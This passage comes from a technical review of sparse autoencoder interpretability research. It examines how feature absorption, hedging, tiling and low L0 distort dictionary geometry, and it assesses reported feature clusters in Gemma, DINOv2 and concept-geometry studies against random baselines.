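The first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. h_i accounts for how often feature i fires. The coupling J_ij is positive if two features fire together more than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Ordinary correlations can't separate direct links from indirect ones. For example, a temperature feature and a rainfall feature may fire together only because both appear in weather reports. If a third feature detects weather reports, its couplings to the other two can account for the correlation, and the direct coupling between temperature and rainfall can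 be near zero.

The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a concept. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs of atoms in a group to get a score between −1 and +1. A small group with a score near +1 indicates capture, because the same atoms always fire together. A large group with a score near −1 indicates shattering, because its atoms exclude each other. A large group with mixed signs indicates dilution.

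Negative couplings can reveal a single continuous concept that an SAE has split among several features. Suppose eight features tile temperature and each fires only in its own range. Grouping features by how often they fire together would put each in its own group, as if they represented eight kinds of weather. In the Ising model, strong negative couplings link them. Bhalla and colleagues search for groups using the absolute value of the coupling, J, so mutual exclusion counts as a connection just as firing together does.

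One test compared five similarity measures on nine features, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one feature fires when another does) separated the three concepts most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not recover the groups. The test was easy because it used only nine features from three very different concepts, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is better than the simpler co-activation measure.

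They then applied the method without labels to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 features. The method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. No list of known values exists for checking this last group. Bhalla and colleagues describe such recovery as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

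Mutual exclusion is also harder to test when features are rare. If temperatures appear in 1% of inputs and eight features divide them equally, each feature fires on 0.125% of inputs. Two independent features this rare would fire together only about 1.6 times in a million inputs, so finding no overlap in a sample of that size is weak evidence that two features exclude each other. With 10 million inputs, the expected number is about 16, and finding none would be informative.

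The signs can also be misleading when an SAE uses a compact basis, such as four non-negative atoms for a circle. Opposite atoms in this basis never fire together. If the concept is rare, the other four pairs fire together far more often than chance, so the group has four positive couplings and two negative ones. Its score of 0.33 could count as dilution, even though the four atoms reconstruct the entire circle.

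### Concepts that really come in pieces

Mutual exclusion doesn't prove that a concept is continuous. Monday and Friday are mutually exclusive too, but it wouldn't be an artefact for an SAE to have one feature for each. The weekday prompts that Bhalla and colleagues used also vary the time of day, but they end with the name of the day, and the activations come from that last position, so the inputs have only seven possible endings. If the network arranges the days in a circle, seven features may still misdescribe the geometry, but the seven categories are present in the data.

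The same objection applies to one of Dalili and Mahdavi's examples. They cite Engels and colleagues, who found 9 features for weekdays, 16 for months and 10 for years in an SAE for GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi treat these 35 features as fragments because one group of six directions in their own method responds to all three concepts. But nine features for seven weekdays is close to one per day. A single group for days, months and years may also combine concepts that an analyst would want to separate.

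Temperature, colour and years are better tests of the artefact, though none is perfect. A year is also a string of digits, and Bhalla and colleagues took the activations from the end of the prompt, so features for the last digit may reflect how people write numbers rather than how the autoencoder divides a continuous range. Temperature has a natural boundary at freezing point, and English has separate words for cold and hot weather. If a feature begins to fire at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, the boundary may come from the text or the network rather than the autoencoder.

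Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations in small steps from the average for one range of values to the average for the next. The model's probabilities for words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the network uses these directions, but weaker evidence that it represents temperature as a continuum. The output probabilities depend continuously on the activations, so they would also change smoothly along a path between two separate categories.

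Comparing SAEs gives better evidence that at least some of the boundaries come from the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues found that features from different SAEs matched poorly, both in their decoder directions and in their activations on random text. But the activations matched strongly on a single concept, and the features of each SAE together gave nearly the same coordinates along the shape. One would expect this if each SAE cut the same continuous shape in different places. A more direct test would be to locate the boundaries between temperature features in several SAEs and check whether they coincide, and whether the activations are sparser there.

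## How correlated and nested concepts distort the dictionary

An SAE can also misrepresent concepts that don't vary continuously. This can happen when concepts are nested, as when every mention of an apple is also a mention of a fruit, or when they tend to occur together. A dictionary that mixes such concepts can have a lower training loss than one that keeps them separate. Its decoder directions then look related even if the network stores the concepts in perpendicular directions.

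### How nesting creates a family of directions

Suppose a network represents fruit in general by a direction p, and adds c₁ for apples, c₂ for bananas and so on, where all these directions are orthogonal unit vectors. A text about apples gives the activation p + c₁. If the dictionary's atoms are p, c₁, c₂ and so on, reconstructing this activation takes a coefficient of 1 on both p and c₁, for an L1 norm of 2. If the atom (p + c₁)/√2 replaces c₁, it reconstructs the activation alone with a coefficient of √2, which lowers the L1 norm to about 1.41. The dictionary stays the same size, and p remains available for texts about fruit in general. In this effect, called absorption, the apple atom includes the fruit direction and the fruit feature no longer fires on apples.

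The same replacement saves 29% for every other fruit. But the new atoms all contain p, so any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whereas c₁ and c₂ had a similarity of 0. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a map of decoder directions would show the fruits as a tight cluster. The similarity is 0.2 if the network represents fruit half as strongly as the specific kind, and 0.8 if it represents fruit twice as strongly.

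The saving depends on the specific concepts never appearing together. A text about both apples and bananas gives the activation p + c₁ + c₂. The two absorbed atoms together supply too much p, and no other atom can subtract the surplus because coefficients can't be negative. The best reconstruction leaves a squared error of 0.33, while separate atoms can rebuild the activation exactly.

The nesting behind this family is real, since apples and bananas are both fruit. The activations p + c₁ and p + c₂ have a similarity of 0.5, so someone sorting texts would be right to put them together. The map's error is that it makes the network's directions for what is specific to apples and to bananas look close, when they are at right angles. This matters for interventions too, because removing the apple atom's contribution from an activation also removes the fruit component.

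Activations alone can't show which description is right, though. If apples never appear without fruit, a network that uses p and c₁ together produces the same activations as one with a single direction for apples, 60° from its single direction for bananas. Distinguishing the two networks requires evidence about how later layers use the fruit component.

### Absorption in toy models and in Gemma

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *A is for Absorption* and named it feature absorption. Their toy model had four orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions and an L1 SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one concept occur only when a second, more general concept did, in a fifth of those cases. The general concept's feature stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present, and the specific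 feature's decoder direction became the sum of the two concepts' directions. The two concepts that remained independent were unaffected.

They also prove that absorption lowers the loss. Their proof uses atoms of the form c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (separate) to 1 (fully absorbed). Reconstruction is perfect throughout, while the L1 cost falls steadily. The proof doesn't fix the length of the atoms, which exaggerates the saving. With atoms of length 1, the cost for an input with both concepts is

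(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This still keeps falling as δ increases, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1. A smaller λ therefore weakens the incentive to absorb but doesn't remove it.

The effect is weaker in less tidy data. When the general concept varied in strength, its feature still fired at 0.22 on a typical input that contained both concepts. When 5% of the specific concept's occurrences lacked the general one, the general feature fired at 0.67. These values correspond to a δ of 0.78 and 0.33 in the formula. Several specific atoms that had absorbed the general concept to the same degree would have similarities of 0.38 and 0.10 respectively, so a few exceptions to the nesting would be enough to make the atoms much less similar.

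Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it in a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2, trained on 12 concepts, one of them nested in another. Each input had 2.14 active concepts on average, slightly above the limit of 2. Absorption reduces the number of features needed to 1.9, which is within the limit.

In the experiment on a trained network, Gemma 2 2B had to give the first letter of a word, and the Gemma Scope SAEs decomposed its activations into features. One SAE feature fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. Deleting the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's confidence in the letter S. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) gave a direction for S, and deleting the "short" feature had no significant effect once its component along that direction was removed. The model therefore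 relies on the S component of the "short" feature, which activations alone couldn't have shown.

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure is probably an underestimate, since it counts only cases where one feature takes over and the general feature does not activate at all.

However, the measured geometry looks very different from the fruit example. The "short" feature had a similarity of only 0.12 to the S probe, and absorbing features typically had between 0.05 and 0.15. If two such features share only the S direction, their similarity to each other is about 0.12², or 0.014, which is less than chance produces. The probe may only approximate the S direction, since the main S feature has a similarity of only about 0.6 to the probe. Correcting for that raises the estimate to 0.04, so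 first letters alone would not produce a visible family. But a word's feature may absorb many general concepts, and two features that share ten of them, each at 0.2, would have a similarity of 0.4.

Comparing the encoder with the decoder can help expose such a family. In the toy model, the encoder weights for a specific concept still point along c alone, although its decoder direction also contains p. Siblings with similar decoder directions but dissimilar encoder weights are therefore candidates for absorption, though Chanin and colleagues caution that such a difference may have other causes.

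A strong penalty can instead erase the specific concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for this outcome, in which a shared parent atom stands for the whole family. Suppose k children are active, each with a component of its own of size α, and every active atom costs λ. Using only the parent atom adds α²k to the squared error and saves k − 1 atoms, so it is cheaper once λ exceeds

λ_c = α²k/(k − 1)

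With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.28 for ten. Beyond this threshold, a map of the dictionary would show a single fruit atom even though the network represents many kinds of fruit, much as SPoSE can merge fruit with vegetables.

### Hedging when the dictionary is too narrow

Absorption occurs when the dictionary has room for both concepts. Concepts also mix when the dictionary is too small for both, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

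Their simplest case has one SAE feature and two orthogonal concepts. The first concept occurs in 25% of inputs, and the second occurs in a fifth of those inputs and nowhere else. The trained feature should represent the first concept, but its direction also contained about a quarter as much of the second. A short calculation explains the figure. Without biases or a penalty, the single direction with the lowest mean squared error is the one along which the activations have the largest average squared length, and it contains 0.24 times as much of the second concept as of the first. Its error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a direction that represents the first concept alone.

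When concepts are nested, a stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent a feature from mixing them, because the mixed feature fires no more often than the pure one. A stronger penalty also doesn't help when the concepts are negatively correlated, in which case the feature includes a negative component of the second concept. A strong penalty prevented mixing only when the concepts were positively correlated but not nested, because mixing then makes the feature fire on additional inputs.

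Hedging can add part of the same missing concept to several features, which makes their directions more alike. If two otherwise orthogonal features each contain a quarter as much of a third concept as of their own, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.06. The increase is the same if both contain a negative quarter, so features for recipes and tax law could look slightly related because texts on both subjects tend not to mention football.

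To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose whatever the new features represent. The change was larger than for random directions at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, and far larger at 4,096 and below. BatchTopK SAEs appeared to hedge more than L1 SAEs. The measure may also detect some tiling, because a new feature on a tiled concept shifts its neighbours.

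### When L0 is wrong

Allowing too few active features has much the same effect as having too few atoms. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built synthetic activations from 50 orthogonal concepts in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and 11 active on average. A BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 11 recovered every concept. With L0 at 18, some features mixed several concepts, but many were still correct. With L0 at 5, every feature was a mixture.

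When L0 is too low, the correct dictionary scores worse on the training objective than one with mixed features. At an L0 of 5, the correct dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose features were mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the correct dictionary is then not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it when it starts there. Researchers commonly rank SAEs by how well they reconstruct inputs at a given L0, and in this case they would rank the wrong dictionary higher.

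A smaller model shows how a family can form without nesting. It had five concepts, one of which was correlated with the other four, while those four were uncorrelated with each other. Lowering L0 from the true value of 2 to 1.8 was enough for the features for those four to take on a share of the fifth concept, with the same sign as the correlation. The four directions became more alike whether that correlation was positive or negative.

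Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to choose L0. They average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, and in the 50-concept model this average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small sets of features best predicted labels for the text at roughly the same L0. Public SAEs often have an L0 below 100, so some of the similarity between their decoder directions may come from the low L0.

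The method assumes that the network's own directions are nearly orthogonal. If the network stores related concepts close together, the lowest average similarity may not indicate the right L0. It would also be circular to choose an SAE this way and then cite its lack of clusters as a finding about the network. The minimum was very broad for one of the Gemma layers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong.

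There may also be no single right L0, because a value that suits one concept may be too low or too high for another. In the 2024 absorption study, Chanin and colleagues found that individual features matched first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below 200. The best value also differed between letters. The two studies used different SAEs and different tasks, so they don't contradict each other directly.

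Absorption can occur even when L0 is well chosen. A dictionary with absorption reconstructs nested concepts with fewer active features, so it can use the remaining active features to reconstruct other information, which a real network nearly always contains.

### A phase diagram without mergers

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tested whether more nesting in the data produces more absorption, as one would expect. It used 256 concepts in random directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at once when none were nested, and varied the share of concepts in parent–child pairs, the L1 penalty and the size of the SAE. An atom counted as a merger if it was almost exactly a combination of two concepts and not too close to either, as (p + c₁)/√2 would be.

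For two nested concepts, theory predicts that the best dictionary has one atom for the parent and one for the combination. None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment contained a merger, even when every concept belonged to a nested pair, and none recovered all 256 concepts. With a faster training method, 3,300 more SAEs covered all 165 combinations of settings, and none of these contained a merger or recovered every concept either.

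The SAEs in the main experiment ended up in what Plascencia calls a diffuse phase. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. For a typical concept, the closest atom had a similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73. Training one group of SAEs for twice as long changed almost nothing.

The zeros are weaker evidence against absorption than they appear. Recovery failed even without nesting, so hardly any atoms were aligned with single concepts. The SAEs were also much less sparse than the Gemma Scope SAE with the "short" feature. They used about 75 to 123 of their 256 or 512 features per input, whereas it used 59 of about 16,000. The nested concepts were rare too. A child appeared in only one in 32 of its parent's occurrences, compared with one in five in the 2024 toy model, so merging them would have saved little. Atoms that mix three or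 more concepts also don't count as mergers, although they are just as wrong.

The experiment shows that a trained dictionary can differ greatly from the one theory predicts. The similarity of 0.5 in the fruit example is therefore a property of one low-loss dictionary, and training may not produce it.

Absorption may also fade in large dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that general concepts that disappear as an SAE grows should return once it is large enough, if L0 is suitable. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was highest at one of the two largest sizes, and in some cases a general concept faded and then returned.

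This seems to conflict with the finding that wider Gemma SAEs absorb more, possibly because a text can mention two cities or two species, while a word has only one first letter. The text about apples and bananas shows that absorbed atoms reconstruct such combinations of specific concepts badly, which favours keeping the general concept separate.

### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general features intact. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, training uses several nested dictionaries, and each has to reconstruct the input without the features outside it. If the fruit feature belongs to the smallest dictionary and the apple feature doesn't, the fruit feature has to fire on apples too, because otherwise the smallest dictionary's squared error would be 2 instead of 1.

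The small inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues conclude in their hedging study that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging. Absorption removes part of the specific concepts from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds some, so they tried to balance the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight. In a toy model with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE.

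The experiment on Gemma 2 2B used five nested dictionaries, the largest with 32,768 features. Each smaller dictionary's weight was the next larger one's multiplied by a constant factor. A factor of about 0.75 kept absorption low and gave better results than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on feature splitting, predicting labels from a few features, and one test of removing a chosen concept. A second removal test, which should measure the same thing, gave better results at higher factors, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They don't expect any single factor to remove both problems, because the right balance differs between features.

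Other evidence on Matryoshka SAEs is mixed. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that they tend to do best or nearly best on several tests, but notes that they are not guaranteed to learn the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. Their poor recovery in the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues is little evidence about absorption, because the concepts in that test were independent and so had none of the nesting that the design is meant to handle.

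*C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to penalties that treat each input separately, and adds a term that rewards consistency across inputs. It reports significantly less of both problems without worse reconstruction.

Fixing how the dictionary handles nested concepts would not stop it from combining independent ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes features for "red triangle" that replace separate features for "red" and "triangle", with the same reconstruction and a lower L0. If three colours and three shapes have orthogonal directions of equal strength, there are nine such combined features. Each has a similarity of 0.5 to the four that share its colour or shape and 0 to the other four. A map of these features would show overlapping families by colour and by shape, although the network stores six unrelated directions and neither property is nested in the other.

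Absorption rates and label predictions don't measure how much of this similarity a remedy removes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations with adjustable correlations and hierarchies, in which a child concept can be active only when its parent is. Because the true directions are known, researchers could use such data to compare the similarities between decoder directions with those between the true directions, before and after each remedy.

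## Groups reported among the features of language models

The first evidence that SAE features form groups was visual. According to *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), two teams at Anthropic (Bricken and colleagues, 2023; Templeton and colleagues, 2024) mapped SAE features with UMAP and noticed "neighborhoods" of related features. Earlier toy models had led researchers to expect feature directions to be nearly at right angles to one another. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) lists these groups among the reasons to doubt the SAE method's assumption that features are independent and atomic. But absorption, hedging and tiling can also give features related directions, so the groups may come from the dictionary rather than the network.

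### What a two-dimensional map can distort

UMAP preserves only local geometry, as Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of the vision model DINOv2. UMAP rescales distances around each point, so a feature's nearest neighbour lands close to it whether the two are nearly parallel or nearly at right angles. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the nearest neighbour typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.08, or an angle of about 85°. The gap between two clusters on a UMAP plot is therefore a poor measure of how far apart their features are.

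A UMAP map can also fail to show groups. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examines SAEs for Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. UMAP maps of the decoder directions showed no structure, but the features formed clear modules when the researchers linked those that fire together. Pairs of features from the same module were only 0.075 standard deviations more similar in direction than other pairs. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair from within a module is more similar than a random pair from two modules just 52% of the time.

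### Lobes in a Gemma dictionary

Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire in the same documents also have similar decoder directions. Their main analysis used a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an average L0 of 41. Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so the results are not direct evidence about the effects of an L1 penalty.

Li and colleagues first measured how often features were active together, without using the features' directions. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, through the model and divided them into blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. Two features co-occurred if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block. Each pair's score was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If two features each appear in 1,000 of 10,000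 blocks, they would share about 100 by chance. If they share 500, phi is 0.44.

Spectral clustering then divided the features into groups by treating the scores as strengths of links in a network and cutting the network where the links are weak. The researcher chooses how many groups to make. Li and colleagues call the groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. To label the lobes, Li and colleagues used 10,000 documents with known sources and recorded the lobe with the largest share of active features in each block. Four other measures of co-occurrence also found the code and mathematics lobe, but phi gave the best match with the decoder directions.

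These groups mainly reflect subject matter because features are counted over long blocks of text. Eight features that tile temperature may never fire on the same token, but several of them can fire in the same weather report. Counting by blocks can therefore group features that tiling or absorption has separated. The lobes are also too large to be fragments of single concepts.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports much smaller topic groups in the same language model, each made of a feature and its five partners, the features that fire with it most. When one document followed another, a feature's partners were more active if the new document continued the subject than if it changed the subject. Matched random features showed no such difference, so these groups do reflect the subject of the text. But every feature has five strongest partners, so the procedure would return groups of six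 even if topics blended continuously into each other.

### What the two null hypotheses exclude

In one of two comparisons between the lobes and the decoder directions, Li and colleagues clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions. They then measured how much information one grouping gives about the other. Their measure, adjusted mutual information, averages 0 for chance agreement and is 1 for identical groupings. As a control, they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters. The real score was 954 standard deviations from the scores with shuffled labels.

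For the second comparison, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, using 80% of the features for training and the rest for testing. As a control, they repeated this with random directions in place of the decoder directions. The accuracy with the actual directions was 74 standard deviations from the accuracy with random ones. They conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

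Both controls remove any connection between a feature's direction and its lobe, so the results firmly establish that the two are related. They don't show that the relation is strong, because even a weak one can be many standard deviations from chance when there are many features. If 16,384 features fell into two equal groups under both clusterings, the groupings would need to agree on only about 64% of features to reach 954 standard deviations, compared with 50% by chance. Similarly, the single-cell study's difference of only 0.075 standard deviations would be about 73 standard errors from zero if a tenth of its 10.6 million feature pairs lay within modules and the pairs were independent.

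Neither control tests whether the lobes are separate groups. For example, 1,000 features could be spaced evenly along an arc, from those that fire only in code to those that fire only in conversation, with neighbours sharing the most documents and having the most similar directions. Spectral clustering into two groups would cut this arc near the middle, whether it used shared documents or directions. The two groupings would agree almost perfectly, and a classifier could predict nearly every feature's group from its direction, even though the arc has no gap.

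Li and colleagues found a relation that could be graded in this way. Features with more similar directions had higher phi coefficients, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0. To test for separate lobes, one could calculate the share of each feature's firing that happens in code and look for a dip in the number of features between the two extremes. There is some reason to expect a dip because the Pile combines distinct sources, such as program code and parliamentary proceedings, but features for numbers, brackets or names may fire in all of them.

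Using a different clustering algorithm doesn't settle whether the groups are real either. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups decoder directions that lie in the same low-dimensional subspace, even if they aren't close to each other. This suits a circle tiled by decoder directions, where opposite directions have a cosine similarity of −1 but lie in the same plane. The method divides the dictionary into 512 or 768 groups and keeps those that span at least three dimensions. Like k-means, which it generalises, it would divide the directions into clusters even if there were no real groups, so its clusters are only candidates for further tests.

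### Why directions might follow co-occurrence

Li and colleagues say they have not explained why this structure forms. One possibility is that the network itself gives similar directions to concepts that occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) introduces a way to study this with known features. It records which of the most frequent words appear in each line or paragraph of a corpus, then trains a small autoencoder to represent these lists in superposition. The words have realistic correlations, and researchers can compare them directly with the learned directions.

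Hedging could produce the same match even if the network's own directions were unrelated. Li and colleagues did not test this hypothesis, but a calculation shows that it could work. Suppose hedging spreads the network's direction m for "this text is code" over other features, adding 0.05m to those that occur mainly in code and subtracting 0.05m from those that occur mainly in prose.

These amounts are small, but a component along m that arises by chance is only about 0.02, so the sign of the component gives the correct lobe for about 99% of features. A classifier could learn this rule from the roughly 13,000 training features. But the shared component would raise the similarity between two features in the same lobe by only 0.0025, far less than the typical chance similarity of 0.02.

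Hedging is plausible because the SAE has an L0 of 41, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs of mixing in their own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B when L0 was below about 200. Gemma Scope also includes an SAE of the same width for layer 12 with an L0 of 176, which Li and colleagues used for another measurement. A weaker match between the lobes and the directions in that SAE would support the hedging hypothesis.

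The match might not require a trained dictionary. If code and prose have different average activations, any feature whose encoder direction points even slightly towards the code average will fire more often on code, even if that direction is random. For example, the two averages might each lie 10 units from their midpoint, in a space of 2,304 dimensions where activations within each kind of text have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the direction from the midpoint to one of the averages, which shifts the feature's values by about 0.2. A feature with a threshold that 1% of tokens would pass if their average were at the midpoint then fires on 1.7% of tokens in one kind of text and 0.6% in the other.

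Random features could therefore form lobes, and their directions would predict their lobes. The control with random directions does not exclude this, because the lobes still came from the trained SAE's activations. A stricter control would apply random encoder directions to the same text and calculate new lobes from the result. If these lobes matched the directions just as well, the finding would reflect differences between kinds of text rather than how the SAE or the network arranges its features.

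*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that features at an acute angle are "mathematically confined to co-occurring" and features at an obtuse angle to not co-occurring. In general this is only a tendency. For example, two ReLU features without thresholds on a round Gaussian cloud both fire on 33% of points if their encoder directions are 60° apart, 25% at 90° and 17% at 120°. The paper also reports "bundles" of features for the grammatical number of nouns and verbs that behaved almost identically. On a map, near-duplicates like these could look like a tight group of related concepts when they all represent one concept.

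### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues also compared the cloud of decoder directions with a Gaussian cloud that varies equally in every direction, and found that the real cloud was elongated. The variance along successive principal components fell roughly as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in layers 0 and 24. The hundredth component has 11% as much variance as the first at the steeper slope and 32% at the shallower one. The variance fell much less steeply for the model's activations than for the SAE features. But an elongated cloud can have a single peak, like the simulated data that k-means split in half, so this comparison is not evidence of groups.

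Their measure of clustering makes a fairer comparison, with a Gaussian cloud that has the same covariance. It relies on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and which, for a given covariance, is highest for a Gaussian. Li and colleagues define

clustering entropy = H_gauss − H

where H_gauss is the entropy of the matching Gaussian and H is the entropy of the features. They estimate H from each feature's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, after reducing the cloud to its 100 largest principal components.

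A positive clustering entropy means that the cloud isn't Gaussian, but the cloud may still have no clusters. In one dimension, the clustering entropy is 0.17 for two equal bell curves with centres four standard deviations apart, and 0.18 for values spread evenly over an interval, which have no groups.

The reported result is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues conclude that features cluster especially strongly in the middle layers and cite the lower clustering entropy there as support, but by their own definition a lower value means less clustering. Their printed formula for H_gauss also adds the full logarithm of each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, while the standard formula adds half of it. If the calculation contained the same error, correcting it could change the differences between layers. This part of the study therefore gives little evidence for or against clusters.

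At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for parallelograms of concepts, such as man, woman, king and queen, where the step from man to woman matches the step from king to queen. Their first search among SAE features found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, the parallelograms became much clearer after linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses known labels to find directions that separate groups. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, LDA can also separate randomly labelled noise, just as a suitable direction could split the 50 random points in 100 dimensions. Repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

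### Concept geometry in random data

Random controls led researchers to revise the evidence for another claim about how language models arrange concepts. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied unembedding vectors rather than SAE features. A model uses unembedding vectors to score each possible next token. The researchers whitened these vectors, rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions, and then estimated a vector for each concept from the words that belong to it.

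Their theory predicts that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". In the theory, a set of categories such as mammal, bird and fish also forms the corners of a polytope (a shape with flat sides, such as a triangle or pyramid). Measurements of Gemma 2B that included 593 noun concepts from WordNet agreed with the predicted right angles.

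Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that random data give similar results. They ran the same code on five nonsense categories, which also produced polytopes and right angles. One category included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine", according to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique. Animal categories also produced polytopes and right angles when a random matrix replaced the model's unembedding vectors.

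Golechha and colleagues explain the right angles with a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors a, b, c, d, e and f perpendicular. Now invent a category "blegg" that contains the first three tokens and a subcategory "lant" that contains only the first. With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. If the token vectors have length 1, the inner product of "blegg" with the difference "lant" − "blegg" is ⅓ − ⅓ = 0, although neither word means anything. (The critique itself uses the sum a + b + c, for which this relation fails, but the argument works with the average.)

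Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B are already nearly perpendicular. A few random vectors there also almost always form the corners of a polytope, because none lies between the others.

In a reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones in a revised version of the paper. Park rejected one example from the critique, a plot in which joy and sadness seemed to be at right angles, because it didn't use an estimated vector for joy. With that vector included, the similarity between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the similarity between sadness and the difference between the two was 0.68.

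One new baseline paired each concept with a randomly chosen parent, and the right angles disappeared. Another shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which removes their meaning but keeps every mammal word an animal word. The right angles remained, as expected from the "blegg" example. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the words used for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". The similarity stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the right angles partly reflect meaning. The polytopes have no comparable support, since Park's defence of them in the reply is that they follow from how the paper defines concept vectors.

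In the real model, sibling concepts such as mammal and bird had similar vectors, but in the shuffled baseline they did not. Absorption may therefore not be the only reason that an SAE gives related concepts similar directions, since the concepts can lie close together in a network without any sparsity penalty. Park and colleagues expect SAE features for animal, mammal and bird to be strongly collinear for this reason. Their method covers only the final layer, however, so it can't show whether the same is true of the middle layers, where Li and colleagues found the lobes.

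### A vision dictionary against two baselines

Fel and colleagues used stricter geometric baselines. Their SAE has 32,000 atoms for the 768-dimensional activations of DINOv2, with about eight active per image patch. They compared these atoms with random directions and with a Grassmannian frame, a set of directions whose largest pairwise similarity is as small as possible. The largest similarity in their approximate frame was 0.066, while for 32,000 random directions it would be about 0.2.

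Most of the trained atoms were nearly at right angles to each other, but more pairs were highly similar than in either baseline, and some atoms formed small, tight clusters. Some atoms pointed in almost opposite directions and represented opposite properties, such as a person on the left and a person on the right. The atoms also varied much more along some directions than others.

These results show that the atoms are neither random nor spread out as far as possible, but not that the clusters reflect separate concepts. This SAE requires every atom to be a weighted average of 128,000 k-means centres of real activations, so the atoms can inherit the activations' uneven spread, which neither baseline reproduces. Fel and colleagues describe the atoms' uneven variance as consistent with that of the activations. Random directions with the same covariance would be a closer comparison.

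Features that fired together were only slightly more likely to have similar directions. The correlation was 0.28, so co-activation explains about 8% of the variation in similarity. The co-activation data showed no clear clusters, and a UMAP plot showed no strong modules. This looks weaker than the match between the Gemma lobes and their directions, but the two studies measured co-activation differently. Fel and colleagues counted features that fire on the same image patch, while Li and colleagues counted features that fire anywhere in a long block of text.

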